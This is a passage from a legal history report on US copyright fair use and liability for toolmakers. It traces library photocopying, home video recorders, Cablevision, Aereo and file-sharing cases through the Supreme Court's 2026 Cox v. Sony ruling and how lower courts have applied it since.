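2. The owner says that the user should have paid a licence fee, and that the missing fee is harm.
3. An owner can insist on a fee only for a use that the law forbids without permission.
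4. The law forbids the use only if it is not fair.
5. An owner who counts the fee as harm has therefore assumed that the use is not fair, which is what the court has to decide.

The trial judge had described everyone who received a photocopy as a potential source of royalties. In a footnote, the Court of Claims majority replied that this assumed the copyright owner had a right to license the copying. If courts counted every missing fee as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would favour the owner in every case, because no one who relies on fair use has paid.

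The Second Circuit conceded this in *Texaco* and tried to solve the problem by counting only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". A publisher could not claim lost fees in a market it had no interest in entering. Photocopying qualified because the Copyright Clearance Center was already selling licences for it, and the lost fees were the main reason the court found substantial harm.

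The Sixth Circuit objected that the 1973 reasoning would stop a publisher from complaining of lost revenue even if someone printed exact copies of a whole book and called this fair use, since the complaint would assume a right to the revenue. The example is weaker than it looks because a pirate edition takes sales from the publisher's own edition. Those sales would fall whether or not the publisher had any legal rights, so a court can find harm without counting licence fees. Photocopying fees are different because hardly anyone would pay them without a legal reason to.

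A better objection is that refusing to count fees ignores income that publishers depend on. The three publishers in the Michigan case were together collecting nearly $500,000 a year in permission fees, and would have lost much of it if every copyshop had done what Smith did. The survival of a small journal like *Medicine* might have depended on $10,000 a year.

The *Texaco* approach is circular because court rulings help create the market that courts then measure. Copyshops began paying after the *Kinko's* decision, and five years later the Sixth Circuit treated their payments as evidence of the market that Smith was harming. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote in his *Texaco* dissent that the market for photocopying licences would not take shape unless courts first rejected fair use. In *Amicus Curiae Georgia Attorney General*, a brief supporting Smith, Bowers and Hobbs complained that the *Kinko's*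 and *Texaco* rulings gave publishers the power to set up a licensing system.

In the 1973 case, Williams & Wilkins had a licensing programme and had signed up three libraries, but the licences had earned no royalties. Latman told the justices that the publisher had heard there would be no royalties until a court ordered the government to pay them. So one reason the market barely existed was that libraries were waiting to see whether they had to pay. When a court looks for a licensing market, what it finds depends partly on how people expected courts to rule.

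Moss suggested asking how far the missing fees would discourage people from creating and publishing new work. This avoids the circularity because the answer does not depend on who holds the right, but the evidence is hard to get. In the 1973 case the authors were not paid, so any effect would have had to come through the publisher. The same dispute has arisen again over licences for AI training data.

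In 2008 three academic publishers sued officials of Georgia State University, where professors were posting book excerpts online for their students without paying. In 2012 the trial judge found that five of the 48 excerpts she had considered for fair use infringed copyright. She counted lost fees as serious harm only where the publisher had offered a digital licence for the excerpt. In 2014 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Alabama and Florida, rejected her fixed limit of one chapter or ten per cent of a book, and the equal weight she gave the four fair-use factors. It agreed that the availability of a licence mattered, but held that this did not by itself decide whether a use was fair. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her again in 2018. She ruled again in 2020, and the university still won on most of the excerpts.

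### Did the 1973 holding survive?

In 1999 the holding was still valid for copyright suits against the federal government, the only suits in which it was ever binding, and no court had overruled it.

The judges in the 1973 case excluded computer technology from their ruling. The Second and Sixth Circuits later declined to apply it to a company and a copyshop, even though both used ordinary photocopiers. Georgia State won most of its case for a reason the 1973 judges would have recognised, that a nonprofit school should have more freedom to copy than a business. But it won only after a court had checked which licences were for sale.

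The ruling had its greatest practical effect from November 1973 until the new Act took effect in January 1978, a little over four years. After that, libraries could rely on section 108 and the guidelines, although federal agencies could still cite the ruling when the Copyright Clearance Center asked them to pay. The ruling faced its first serious test after three years, when Congress wrote section 108. For ordinary library copying, the outcome was "replaced by statute" in practice, even if Moss was right that the ruling remained good law. For copying by companies and copyshops, it was "distinguished".

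Scientists at NIH and Texaco both used photocopiers, so neither outcome resulted from a new machine. The main change between the two cases was that, by the time of the Texaco case, publishers had an office that sold permission to copy.

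## Video recorders and home taping

Sony released the Betamax in 1975, and JVC released the rival VHS recorder a year later. The industry expected people to buy the machines for films on cassette and doubted that many would want to tape television, according to *50 Years of the Video Cassette Recorder*, a history from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Universal and Disney, which sold programmes to television, sued Sony over home taping in a federal court in Los Angeles on 11 November 1976, three weeks after Congress enacted the new Copyright Act. The case lasted more than seven years.

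The studios also sued Sony's advertising agency, four retailers and one Betamax owner, William Griffiths. Griffiths was a client of the studios' law firm and had agreed to be a defendant, and the studios wanted no money from him. They needed him because Sony itself had copied nothing. Sony could be liable only if its customers were infringing copyright and a court held it responsible for their infringement.

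Litman (2015) shows in *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31* that Congress had not considered either point. In 1971 a congressman asked whether a bill protecting sound recordings would stop his son from taping songs off the radio, and a Copyright Office official told him it would not. Nobody seems to have suggested to Congress that the recorder's manufacturer might be liable.

### What people did with the Betamax

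A Betamax cost roughly $875 to $1,000, and a three-hour tape about $21. The studios and Sony each commissioned a telephone survey of owners in the summer of 1978. *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of Amer* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, reports the results. In the studios' survey of 805 owners, 75.4 per cent used the machine for time-shifting at least half the time. In Sony's survey of 998, 96 per cent had taped a programme they would otherwise have missed. Of the taped programmes that owners in Sony's survey had watched in the past month, they had played 70.4 per cent only once.

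Owners also kept tapes, averaging about 32 cassettes in one survey and 25 in the other. Griffiths had about 100. He had meant to build a library, but found it too expensive and was recording over old tapes.

The studios feared that viewers would skip the advertisements that paid for the programmes. In Sony's survey, owners fast-forwarded through advertisements in about a quarter of playbacks. They made 82.4 per cent of their recordings while they were out or watching another channel, so they could not use the pause button to leave the advertisements off the tape.

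The two studios conceded that the Betamax had not yet caused them any measurable financial loss, and both had done very well in 1978. Their executives predicted that taping would exhaust interest in reruns and split the live audience, but none could say when.

Judge Warren Ferguson ruled for Sony on both points in 1979. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, reversed his ruling. It held that fair use did not cover taping a programme simply to watch it, and that recorders had no substantial lawful use because almost all television was copyrighted.

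Before the Supreme Court ruled, Congress held seven hearings and considered nine bills, none of which became law. Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, compared the recorder to the Boston Strangler, then admitted that he owned one and did not expect anyone to sue him. Even the industry's own bills would have exempted home viewers and imposed a royalty on machines and tapes instead.

### Five votes to four

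After the Supreme Court first heard the case, in January 1983, most of the justices leaned towards the studios, and Harry Blackmun began drafting an opinion in the studios' favour. Blackmun had stepped aside from the library photocopying case because he had once been the Mayo Clinic's lawyer. Litman reports that Blackmun's notes show he would have cast the fifth vote against the libraries.

John Paul Stevens circulated a rival opinion. He wanted to exempt home copying altogether, partly because the Act set minimum damages of $200 for every work infringed, which across millions of viewers would mean "truly staggering liability". He could not find five votes for that. Picker (2005), in *Rewinding Sony*, recounts that William Brennan changed his mind during the drafting and decided that the Court should ask whether the recorder had a substantial lawful use, not what its primary use was. The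 justices heard the case again in October, and by January 1984 Stevens had his majority. Blackmun published a revised version of his draft as the dissent.

In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that time-shifting was fair use. Justice Stevens reasoned that because viewers did not profit from their tapes, the law should presume the copying fair unless the copyright owner proved otherwise. Copying an entire programme usually counts against a user, but broadcasters had already invited viewers to watch the whole thing free. On market harm, an owner did not have to wait for losses and could win by showing that harm was likely if the practice became widespread, but the studios had not shown this. Ferguson, the trial judge, had found that ratings companies could count people who taped a programme, that time-shifting would probably help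 reruns, and that nothing supported the prediction that cinema or live television audiences would shrink.

Blackmun answered that fair use exists to help people make new works. If a scholar cannot quote earlier books, the public loses what the scholar would have written, but if a viewer cannot tape a film, only the viewer loses. Quoting a commentator, he said time-shifting was noncommercial only in the sense that stealing jewellery to wear rather than sell is noncommercial. More than 80 per cent of the programmes people taped were entertainment, which copyright protects more strongly than news. He thought the copyright owner should have to show only a possibility of harm when nobody could know what a new machine would do.

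He also counted a harm that Stevens had left out. Some people would have paid to watch a programme at a time that suited them, and the studios were losing that money. This argument is circular in the same way as the one about photocopying fees.

The second holding was the staple article rule, under which it was enough that the machine was "capable of" substantial lawful use. Stevens reasoned that a studio with the power to block the recorder, or to collect a royalty on it, would control a product that copyright does not cover, and that other programme owners would suffer too. Universal and Disney together held well under 10 per cent of the market, and representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues had testified that they did not mind home taping.

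Blackmun agreed that the makers of typewriters and cameras should not be liable, but he wanted the test to depend on actual use. A seller would escape liability if a significant portion of the use was lawful, and could be liable if virtually all of it infringed. Ferguson had not measured the proportion, so Blackmun would have sent the case back. He thought that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" could fail the majority's test. He also accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy, because a court could find Sony liable, order a royalty and leave the machine on sale. The dispute over actual and possible use arose again with file sharing.

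### Ten years of assuming it was legal

The studios had misjudged the recorder. A researcher at the ratings company Nielsen, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *VCR (Very Cool Revolt)*, said that owners taped about 40 per cent less after the first year. Meanwhile, studios began selling and renting films on cassette, and Picker notes that by 2005 home viewing brought in far more than cinema tickets.

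Stevens's reasoning did not last as well as the result. He had presumed that noncommercial copying was fair and that commercial copying was not, and Litman describes how the second presumption hurt people who had traditionally relied on fair use. In 1985 the magazine *The Nation* lost a Supreme Court case over some 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoirs, partly because it was formally a business. Biographers and parodists lost cases too. In the 2 Live Crew case in 1994, the Court abandoned both presumptions but left the finding on home taping in place. By then, Litman argues, consumers, manufacturers and members of Congress all assumed that personal copying was legal, and making it illegal was never politically realistic.

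### The recorder that takes orders

TiVo and ReplayTV began selling digital recorders with hard disks in 1999. These still kept the copy in the viewer's home, and no court decided whether an ordinary digital recorder was lawful, because nobody pursued the question. In 2001 studios and networks sued SonicBlue over ReplayTV models that skipped advertisements automatically and could send programmes to other owners. SonicBlue went bankrupt in 2003 before any ruling, and the next owner of the brand dropped both features. The case fits Litman's complaint that copyright owners have used legal uncertainty to ruin new businesses before a court could decide whether they were lawful.

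Picker thought the ruling had aged badly because it assumed that a maker loses control of a product after selling it. Sony could not alter a Betamax once someone had taken it home. A TiVo dials its maker's servers for programme listings and downloads software updates at the same time, and one update added copy protection that restricted what owners could do with certain programmes. Picker proposed that a company that keeps this kind of control should stay under the lenient staple article test but have a continuing duty to redesign its product to reduce infringement. A company that deliberately gave up control would face a stricter test.

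The proposal concerns sellers, but the TiVo update also matters for viewers. Fair use gives someone who records a programme a defence in court, but it does not require anyone to sell a machine that will make the recording.

### Cablevision's thousand copies

In 2006 Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, announced a recorder that stored programmes on the company's servers instead of in customers' homes. Customers chose a programme with their remote control, and the servers recorded it and later streamed it back to them. The system split the incoming signal into two streams, one that went to viewers live and one that ran through buffers holding no more than 1.2 seconds of a channel at a time. If a customer had asked for a programme, the system copied it from the buffers to a section of hard disk reserved for that customer. If a thousand customers recorded the same film, Cablevision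 stored a thousand identical copies, although a single shared copy would have been much cheaper to store. Each customer could play only their own copy.

Studios and networks sued, and both sides narrowed the case. The plaintiffs accused Cablevision only of direct infringement, and Cablevision agreed not to argue fair use, so the judges never had to decide whether the Betamax finding covered a remote recorder. The trial judge, Denny Chin, ruled against Cablevision in 2007. The Second Circuit reversed in 2008, in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, on three grounds:

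- The data in the buffers disappeared too quickly to count as copies.
- The customer made the recordings, just as the person who presses the button on a home recorder does, even though Cablevision owned the equipment.
- The playbacks were private. Copyright owners control performances that someone transmits "to the public", including to people who watch in different places at different times. The judges asked who could receive each particular transmission. Each playback came from a copy that one customer had made and went only to that customer, so the audience was one household.

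The third ground depended on Cablevision's wasteful practice of storing a separate copy for each customer. If it had streamed every playback from one master copy, the transmissions might have been public. The judges warned that a company could not escape all liability just by assigning a copy to each customer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009.

### Aereo's antennas

Aereo, a start-up that launched in New York in 2012, built its service around the Cablevision ruling. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a programme that was on the air, Aereo's system tuned an antenna that no one else could use at the same time, saved a separate copy of the broadcast in the subscriber's own folder, and streamed it from there a few seconds behind the live signal. Cablevision had paid for the right to carry the channels it recorded, but Aereo paid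 the broadcasters nothing.

The broadcasters asked for an order stopping the near-live service. In 2013 the Second Circuit refused by two votes to one, because its 2008 decision covered transmissions from individual copies. Chin, who had since joined the appeals court, dissented and called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrvance", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* in June 2014. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that cable systems did not "perform" the broadcasts they picked up and sent to subscribers, and Congress rewrote the law in 1976 to reverse those rulings. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that Aereo was doing much the same thing as those cable systems, so it performed the programmes too. He also held that a company can transmit one performance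 to many people by sending each of them a separate stream, so giving each subscriber a separate copy did not make the service private. The engineering did not change Aereo's commercial purpose or anything subscribers could see.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called this "guilt by resemblance". He thought that Aereo's subscribers performed the programmes, because they chose them, and that Congress should close any loophole in the law. Breyer's approach makes it harder to escape the law by rearranging equipment, but it gives engineers less guidance, since nobody can say in advance how closely a service may resemble a cable company.

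The majority said it was not ruling on remote storage. When the case went back to the trial court, the judge banned Aereo only from streaming programmes while they were still on the air. Aereo had already shut down, and it filed for bankruptcy that November.

No court has overruled the *Cablevision* decision. Its rule that the customer makes the recording survived and influenced courts elsewhere, and a cable company in the Second Circuit can still cite it to defend a remote recorder for channels it has licensed. But Aereo's business depended on the idea that a separate copy for each subscriber makes a near-live stream private, and that no longer holds. In the terms used for *White-Smith*, *Cablevision* is a 2008 appeals court holding, first seriously tested after about four years and narrowed after six.

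### The Hopper

In 2012 the satellite company Dish Network introduced a home recorder called the Hopper. One feature could record everything the four big networks broadcast in prime time each evening and keep it for eight days. Another let viewers automatically skip every commercial in those recordings, usually starting the next morning. Viewers' habits had changed since Ferguson described them in 1979. Ipsos' *DVRs Changing the Way Americans Watch TV* reports that skipping commercials was the most popular of the digital recorder uses surveyed.

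Fox sued, and in 2013 the Ninth Circuit refused to halt the service while the case went on. It agreed with the Second Circuit that the viewer made the copies, and it followed the Betamax ruling in finding that this copying was probably fair. Fox complained mainly about the missing advertisements, but it owned the copyright only in its programmes, so skipping the commercials did not infringe its rights. Fox also pointed to the fees it earned from licensed services such as Hulu. The judges were not convinced that the recording itself did any harm, because Fox often let distributors offer its programmes on demand for no extra fee if they disabled fast-forwarding. In January 2015, Litman notes, the trial court gave Dish final judgment on the claim that it had induced its customers to infringe, again because their copying was fair use.

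The Dish ruling was the clearest extension of the time-shifting holding, nearly thirty years after the Supreme Court's decision. But it did not determine what viewers could do, because Dish needed the networks' permission to carry their channels. When it settled with Fox in 2016, Dish agreed to disable automatic skipping of Fox's commercials for seven days after a programme aired.

### TVEyes

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and sold access to businesses, journalists and politicians for about $500 a month. Clients searched the recordings by keyword, using closed captions, and could watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued over the clips but did not challenge the search function on appeal.

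The Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes in 2018. Judge Dennis Jacobs thought the clips were somewhat transformative because, like time-shifting, they let people watch broadcasts more efficiently. But TVEyes copied nearly everything that Fox News broadcast and sold it, and the fees its clients paid showed that there was a market for licensing clips. Jacobs had been sceptical of evidence from licensing fees in his *Texaco* dissent. He distinguished the Betamax case mainly by who the recordings were for, rather than by the technology, since Betamax owners taped for themselves and TVEyes taped for paying customers.

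### What streaming left of it

An American who records a free broadcast at home can still rely on the 1984 ruling, but fewer people have a reason to. Nielsen reported that in May 2025 streaming overtook broadcast and cable combined as a share of American television viewing. Netflix viewers can start a series at any hour, under a licence that Netflix has already paid for, so they don't need to record it. Viewers who want to keep a copy run into encryption, which a 1998 statute forbids them to break. Live television packages delivered over the internet often include remote recorders, but the sellers' contracts with the networks can limit what viewers may record and skip.

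Blackmun's prediction of a paying market has come true. NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, has cited a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents called on-demand services very or somewhat valuable. If the Betamax case started now, the studios could show a court what people pay to watch when they like, rather than speculate about future harm. They could then ask it to count the lost fees as harm, as the Second Circuit did in *Texaco*. The Ninth Circuit's decision in Fox's case suggests that the studios might still lose, but Sony could no longer win on the evidence it had in 1979.

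Congress has still not said whether most personal copying is legal. Litman attributes this to lobbyists on both sides. Copyright owners oppose any new exemption, and consumer groups and libraries have come to prefer the uncertainty of fair use to the narrow exemption they would probably get.

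## File sharing and the liability of toolmakers

Sony could not tell what people did with a Betamax after buying it. File-sharing companies could stay connected to their users, though some chose not to, and from 2001 courts had to decide how much this difference mattered to the staple article rule. Three services let users copy music for free from other people's computers, and each successive design left its maker knowing less about what users copied.

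### Napster kept a list

Napster's free software let people share songs with each other. The songs were in MP3, a format that compresses music into files small enough to send over the internet. The files stayed on users' computers, but the software sent their names to Napster's servers, which combined them into a directory of everything available at that moment. When someone searched for a song, the server supplied the internet address of a computer that had it, and the file went directly from one user to the other, a method called peer-to-peer sharing.

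Eighteen record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999, and the trial judge ordered it to stop helping users copy their music (Patel, 2000). As many as 87 per cent of the files available on Napster may have been copyrighted, according to the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001).

Napster argued that some users were only downloading songs they already owned on CD, which it compared to time-shifting. The appeals judges answered that Betamax owners watched their tapes at home, while a song listed on Napster was available to millions of strangers. They also weighed against Napster the harm to the market for paid downloads, which record companies had only begun to develop.

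The judges corrected Patel on the staple article rule, though. She had looked at how people were currently using Napster, but the Betamax test depends on what a product can be used for. New bands could use Napster to give their songs away, for example. The judges also refused to infer from the network's design alone that Napster knew about infringement.

Napster lost because it knew about specific infringing files. The record industry's trade association had told it of more than 12,000, and the songs were still available. Sean Parker, a co-founder, had written of the need to "remain ignorant" of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music. The judges held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to remove it is liable for contributory infringement. That holding depended on Napster's directory, which allowed the company to look up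 and block a song after receiving a notice about it.

The judges also found that Napster was probably vicariously liable, because it could bar users and free music attracted more of them. They said the Betamax rule was no defence to that claim. Ochoa notes that Napster could not comply with the court's order and had to shut down.

### Aimster could not read the files

Aimster, started by John Deep, worked through instant-messaging services such as AOL's. Its server still searched online users' computers and matched requests to files, but the software encrypted what users sent each other. Deep argued that he could not have the kind of knowledge Napster had because the encryption prevented him from seeing which songs people were copying.

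The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled against Aimster's founder in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003). Judge Richard Posner, co-author of the 1976 study of how precedents age, wrote that wilful blindness, in which a person strongly suspects wrongdoing and arranges not to find out, counts as knowledge.

Lack of evidence hurt Aimster at least as much. Posner could imagine lawful uses for the service, but Aimster had not shown that anyone had ever used it lawfully. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, and for $4.95 a month its club offered one-click copying of the 40 songs most popular with members. Posner thought a court should ask how likely lawful uses were, not just whether they were physically possible.

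He also proposed a test that is not in the Betamax opinion. If the infringing uses were substantial, the provider would have to show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. Judges decide accident cases the same way, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented.

### Grokster had nothing to look up

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that needed no company server. On Grokster's network, some users' computers served as "supernodes", which held temporary indexes of the files on nearby machines. Some versions of the network used by StreamCast's program, Morpheus, had no indexes, and each computer passed a search request on to others until one had the file.

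Copyright owners told the two companies about 8 million infringing files, compared with 12,000 in Napster's case. But neither company had a directory from which to remove them, and users could have gone on sharing if both had closed. The Ninth Circuit therefore ruled for the companies in 2004. It read its own *Napster* decision to mean that knowledge of specific infringement counts only if the defendant has that knowledge when it can act on it. Otherwise, the Betamax rule protected sellers of products with substantial lawful uses.

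The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Justice David Souter wrote that the lower court had read too much into the 1984 Betamax decision. That decision stopped courts from presuming bad intent merely because a company sold a product that some buyers misused, but it did not require them to ignore other evidence of intent.

The Court had relied on such evidence in 1911, in a case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem company made the film without the copyright owners' permission and sold it to dealers, and cinemas performed it in public. Justice Holmes held Kalem liable because it "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing shows. Souter adopted patent law's inducement rule for copyright. Under this rule, a company that supplies a device in order to get people to infringe copyright with it must answer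 for their infringement, provided that its words or actions make that aim clear.

The evidence against the two companies was mostly about marketing:

- StreamCast ran a service for Napster's users so that it could advertise Morpheus to them. One proposed advertisement asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?"
- Its chief technology officer wrote that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would get the company into the news.
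- Grokster coded its website so that people searching the web for "Napster" would find it, and sent users a newsletter promoting its access to popular copyrighted music.
- Both companies helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films they had downloaded.

Souter added that neither company had tried to filter out infringing files, and that both earned more from advertising as more people used the software. He cautioned that neither fact would have been enough alone, and that knowing customers infringe or giving them ordinary technical support would not have been enough either.

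Another company could have given away the same program without liability if it had not mentioned Napster. The decision gave software firms little guidance on what they could build, though a good deal on what not to write in emails. Grokster shut down that November under a settlement, and StreamCast lost in the trial court the next year. In 2010 a New York judge applied the inducement rule to LimeWire, another file-sharing program.

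### Ten per cent

The studios had also asked the Court to hold that a product used mainly to infringe fails the Betamax test. Souter left that question "for a day when that may be required". Six justices discussed it in two concurring opinions, which reached opposite conclusions.

The figures were not really in dispute. The studios' own expert had estimated that 75 per cent of the files available on Grokster were infringing and another 15 per cent probably were. Breyer (2005) pointed out that this left about 10 per cent, close to the 9 per cent or so of Betamax recordings that programme owners had authorised. Bands such as Wilco and Pearl Jam had permitted some copying of their music, and he expected lawful uses to grow. He thought that Grokster passed the Betamax test, and that the Court should keep the test unchanged because it had protected new technology well.

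Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought that 9 per cent was the wrong comparison, because people mostly used a Betamax for time-shifting, which was lawful even without permission. She also objected to counting lawful files in absolute terms, since a network that carries billions of files will include many lawful ones even if hardly anybody uses it for those. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, read her opinion as saying that the companies should lose under Betamax itself, but she concluded only that they were not entitled to win without a trial.

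Three of the justices who sat in 2005 had also decided the Betamax case, and they split the same way they had in 1984. John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted for Sony, joined Breyer's opinion. William Rehnquist, who had dissented, joined Ginsburg's, as did Anthony Kennedy. Souter, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas joined neither opinion. Post, Bridy and Sandefur, in *"Nice Questions" Unanswered*, called the result a "deferred verdict" on file sharing.

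### Was anyone still following Betamax?

The copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued in *Legal Realism in Action* (2007) that courts still cited the Betamax rule but had abandoned it in practice. In their view, judges were deciding these cases by ordinary tort reasoning, which applies to civil wrongs such as negligence, and asking how blameworthy the defendant was and whether it could reasonably have prevented the harm.

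The three file-sharing cases fit this description. Napster lost for ignoring notices it could have acted on, Aimster for choosing not to know about infringement, and Grokster and StreamCast for intending their software to be used to infringe. Posner's comparison of costs in Aimster was explicit tort reasoning. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit went further in the same direction and held that an operator is liable if it knows of specific infringing material, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access.

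But Menell and Nimmer could draw only on decided cases, and a rule that protects sellers may work mainly by discouraging lawsuits. The rule also affected the reasoning in cases that were fought. The Ninth Circuit said that it was bound by Betamax, and that stopping a network merely because people could infringe on it would violate the decision. Grokster won twice under the rule before losing on other grounds. Courts had narrowed the rule from a general protection for sellers to a limit on what they could infer from a product's design, but they had not abandoned it. It was unclear for another 21 years whether any broader protection remained.

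### Thirteen warnings

File sharers moved to BitTorrent, which let users download pieces of a file from one another and had many lawful uses. The record companies sued thousands of individual users from 2003 to 2008, then turned to the users' internet providers.

In 2013 and 2014 MarkMonitor, an agent for the labels, looked for people offering songs over BitTorrent and recorded their internet addresses. It sent the addresses to Cox in about 163,000 notices. Cox could match an address to a subscriber, so it had knowledge similar to Napster's. But it had no songs or directory entries to remove, so all it could do was disconnect the whole household.

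Cox's policy allowed subscribers 13 strikes, starting with polite requests and ending in termination. Over the two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. According to Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, one internal email read "F the DMCA!!!", a reference to the 1998 safe-harbour statute.

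The jury in the labels' 2018 suit found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded just under $100,000 for each, or $1 billion in total. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the labels did not have to prove their losses. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages, though it thought the jury could infer intent from Cox's wish to keep earning revenue from repeat infringers.

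All nine justices voted to reverse on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas, the only member of the *Grokster* Court still sitting, wrote for seven of them. He held that liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing inducement or a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had not encouraged infringement, since it sent warnings and suspended accounts, and its internet service had many lawful uses.

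### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that liability requires intent but objected to the word "only". The majority said it was applying the Betamax case, *Sony*, and *Grokster*, but she wrote that its limit is "nowhere to be found in either Sony or Grokster".

She relies on the text of those opinions. In 1984 the Court said that the Copyright Act's silence did not rule out liability for helping infringers, since courts impose such liability "in virtually all areas of the law". In 2005, in an opinion Thomas joined, it said that Betamax never displaced other theories of secondary liability and was not meant to foreclose "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law", that is, law made by judges. It is hard to see how two decisions that expressly left room for other kinds of secondary liability can be authority for ruling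 them out.

The majority's best reply would be that, on a strict view of what counts as a holding, the Court's remark in Grokster that Betamax left room for kinds of liability other than inducement was dictum. To rule against Grokster, the Court only had to say that Betamax left room for inducement. This would show that the majority was free to rule out other kinds of liability, but not why it should. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority stopped at the Court's own precedents because Congress usually creates this kind of liability expressly. Ochoa found no discussion in the opinion of policy, legislative history or the lower courts' decisions on file sharing. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case*, called this a "we said what we said" approach to judging.

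Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers, which requires an intent to help them succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent if a defendant acts while substantially certain of the result. But an infringement notice identifies only a connection, so Cox couldn't tell from it who in the house was using the connection or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's connections also served hospitals, student housing and military bases.

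Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson offer a better defence of the result in an article that Sprigman (2026) reviews in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*. They think the difference between a product and a service matters less than whether the provider can stop infringement without also stopping lawful use. Sony could not do this with its video recorders, but YouTube can watch a video that someone complains about and take it down. An internet provider hears about a transfer after it has ended and cannot check that it happened, so it is more like Sony.

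This is a sensible principle, but as Sprigman says, it comes from Cotropia and Gibson and not from the opinion. Napster could block a named song and leave the rest of the service running, so it should be liable under their principle, but not under the majority's rule, which requires more than knowing about the song and doing nothing.

### What was left of the earlier rulings

In *Cox*, 42 years after Betamax, the Court extended the staple article rule to a service. Menell and Nimmer's claim looks much weaker now, since seven justices applied the rule and declined to use ordinary tort reasoning, which only Sotomayor and Jackson would have used. But the Court did not say how much lawful use is enough, because internet access has enough under any interpretation. Thomas quoted the words "substantial" and "commercially significant" from Ginsburg's 2005 concurrence, and she and Breyer had disagreed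 about what those words meant. A service with 10 per cent lawful use is therefore no safer than it was in 2005.

*Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling* (Goldman, 2026) calls the "tailored to infringement" standard "brand-new", and Ochoa notes that Ginsburg never used the word "tailored". Thomas mentions only services when he states the standard, and Sprigman complains that this leaves it unclear whether the standard also covers products.

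The inducement rule from *Grokster* is still valid and matters more now because it is one of only two routes to contributory liability. The decision's passage about other common-law theories no longer has any effect. This report counts *Grokster* as narrowed, though the Court claimed to be following it.

The test of knowledge plus material contribution fared worst. The Second Circuit stated it in 1971, in a case against a concert management company, and every appeals court to consider the question adopted it. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes *Cox* as upending decades of lower-court rulings. The test had lasted 55 years when the majority rejected the Fourth Circuit's version of it without discussing its history. It should therefore be classed as overruled, though it is not yet known how far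 the lower courts will accept this.

*Napster* applied that test, so its rule about specific knowledge is probably no longer good law either, after 25 years. Napster itself might still lose, because *Cox* did not alter vicarious liability. The trial court had also found that Napster promoted its site with screenshots listing infringing files, and a court might now treat that as inducement. Aimster would almost certainly lose, since it could not point to a single lawful use. Posner's comparison of costs, however, does not obviously fit a rule with two fixed categories.

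The Supreme Court may also have undermined its own 1982 trademark precedent, under which a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa points out that this test is almost the same as the one the Court had just rejected for copyright, and that the majority did not mention the precedent. He expects trademark defendants to argue that the trademark test no longer applies either.

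### The lower courts since March

Within weeks, the labels dropped their suits against the internet providers Verizon and Altice. On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a 2024 Fifth Circuit ruling against another provider, Grande, and told that court to reconsider. Later in the year RCN, Grande's sister company, asked a New Jersey judge to dismiss what it called the last such case, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

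Other kinds of defendant have had less success. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit against Twitter by the photographer Michael Grecco's company, which had sent it more than 100 notices about his pictures. On 31 March, six days after *Cox*, a California judge allowed the suit to proceed. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works.

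That is close to the *Napster* rule, and hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. If inducement requires active encouragement, ignoring a notice is not inducement, however specific the notice was. The decision shows that trial judges still find the old reasoning persuasive, but it binds no other court, and it came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. In May another California judge let authors proceed against the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts that allegedly did nothing but fetch a dataset containing pirated books. That ruling fits *Cox* more easily, because the judge considered whether the scripts alone had any lawful use, not the larger software toolkit they came with. Betamax and *Cox* also leave open how finely a court may divide a product before applying the test.

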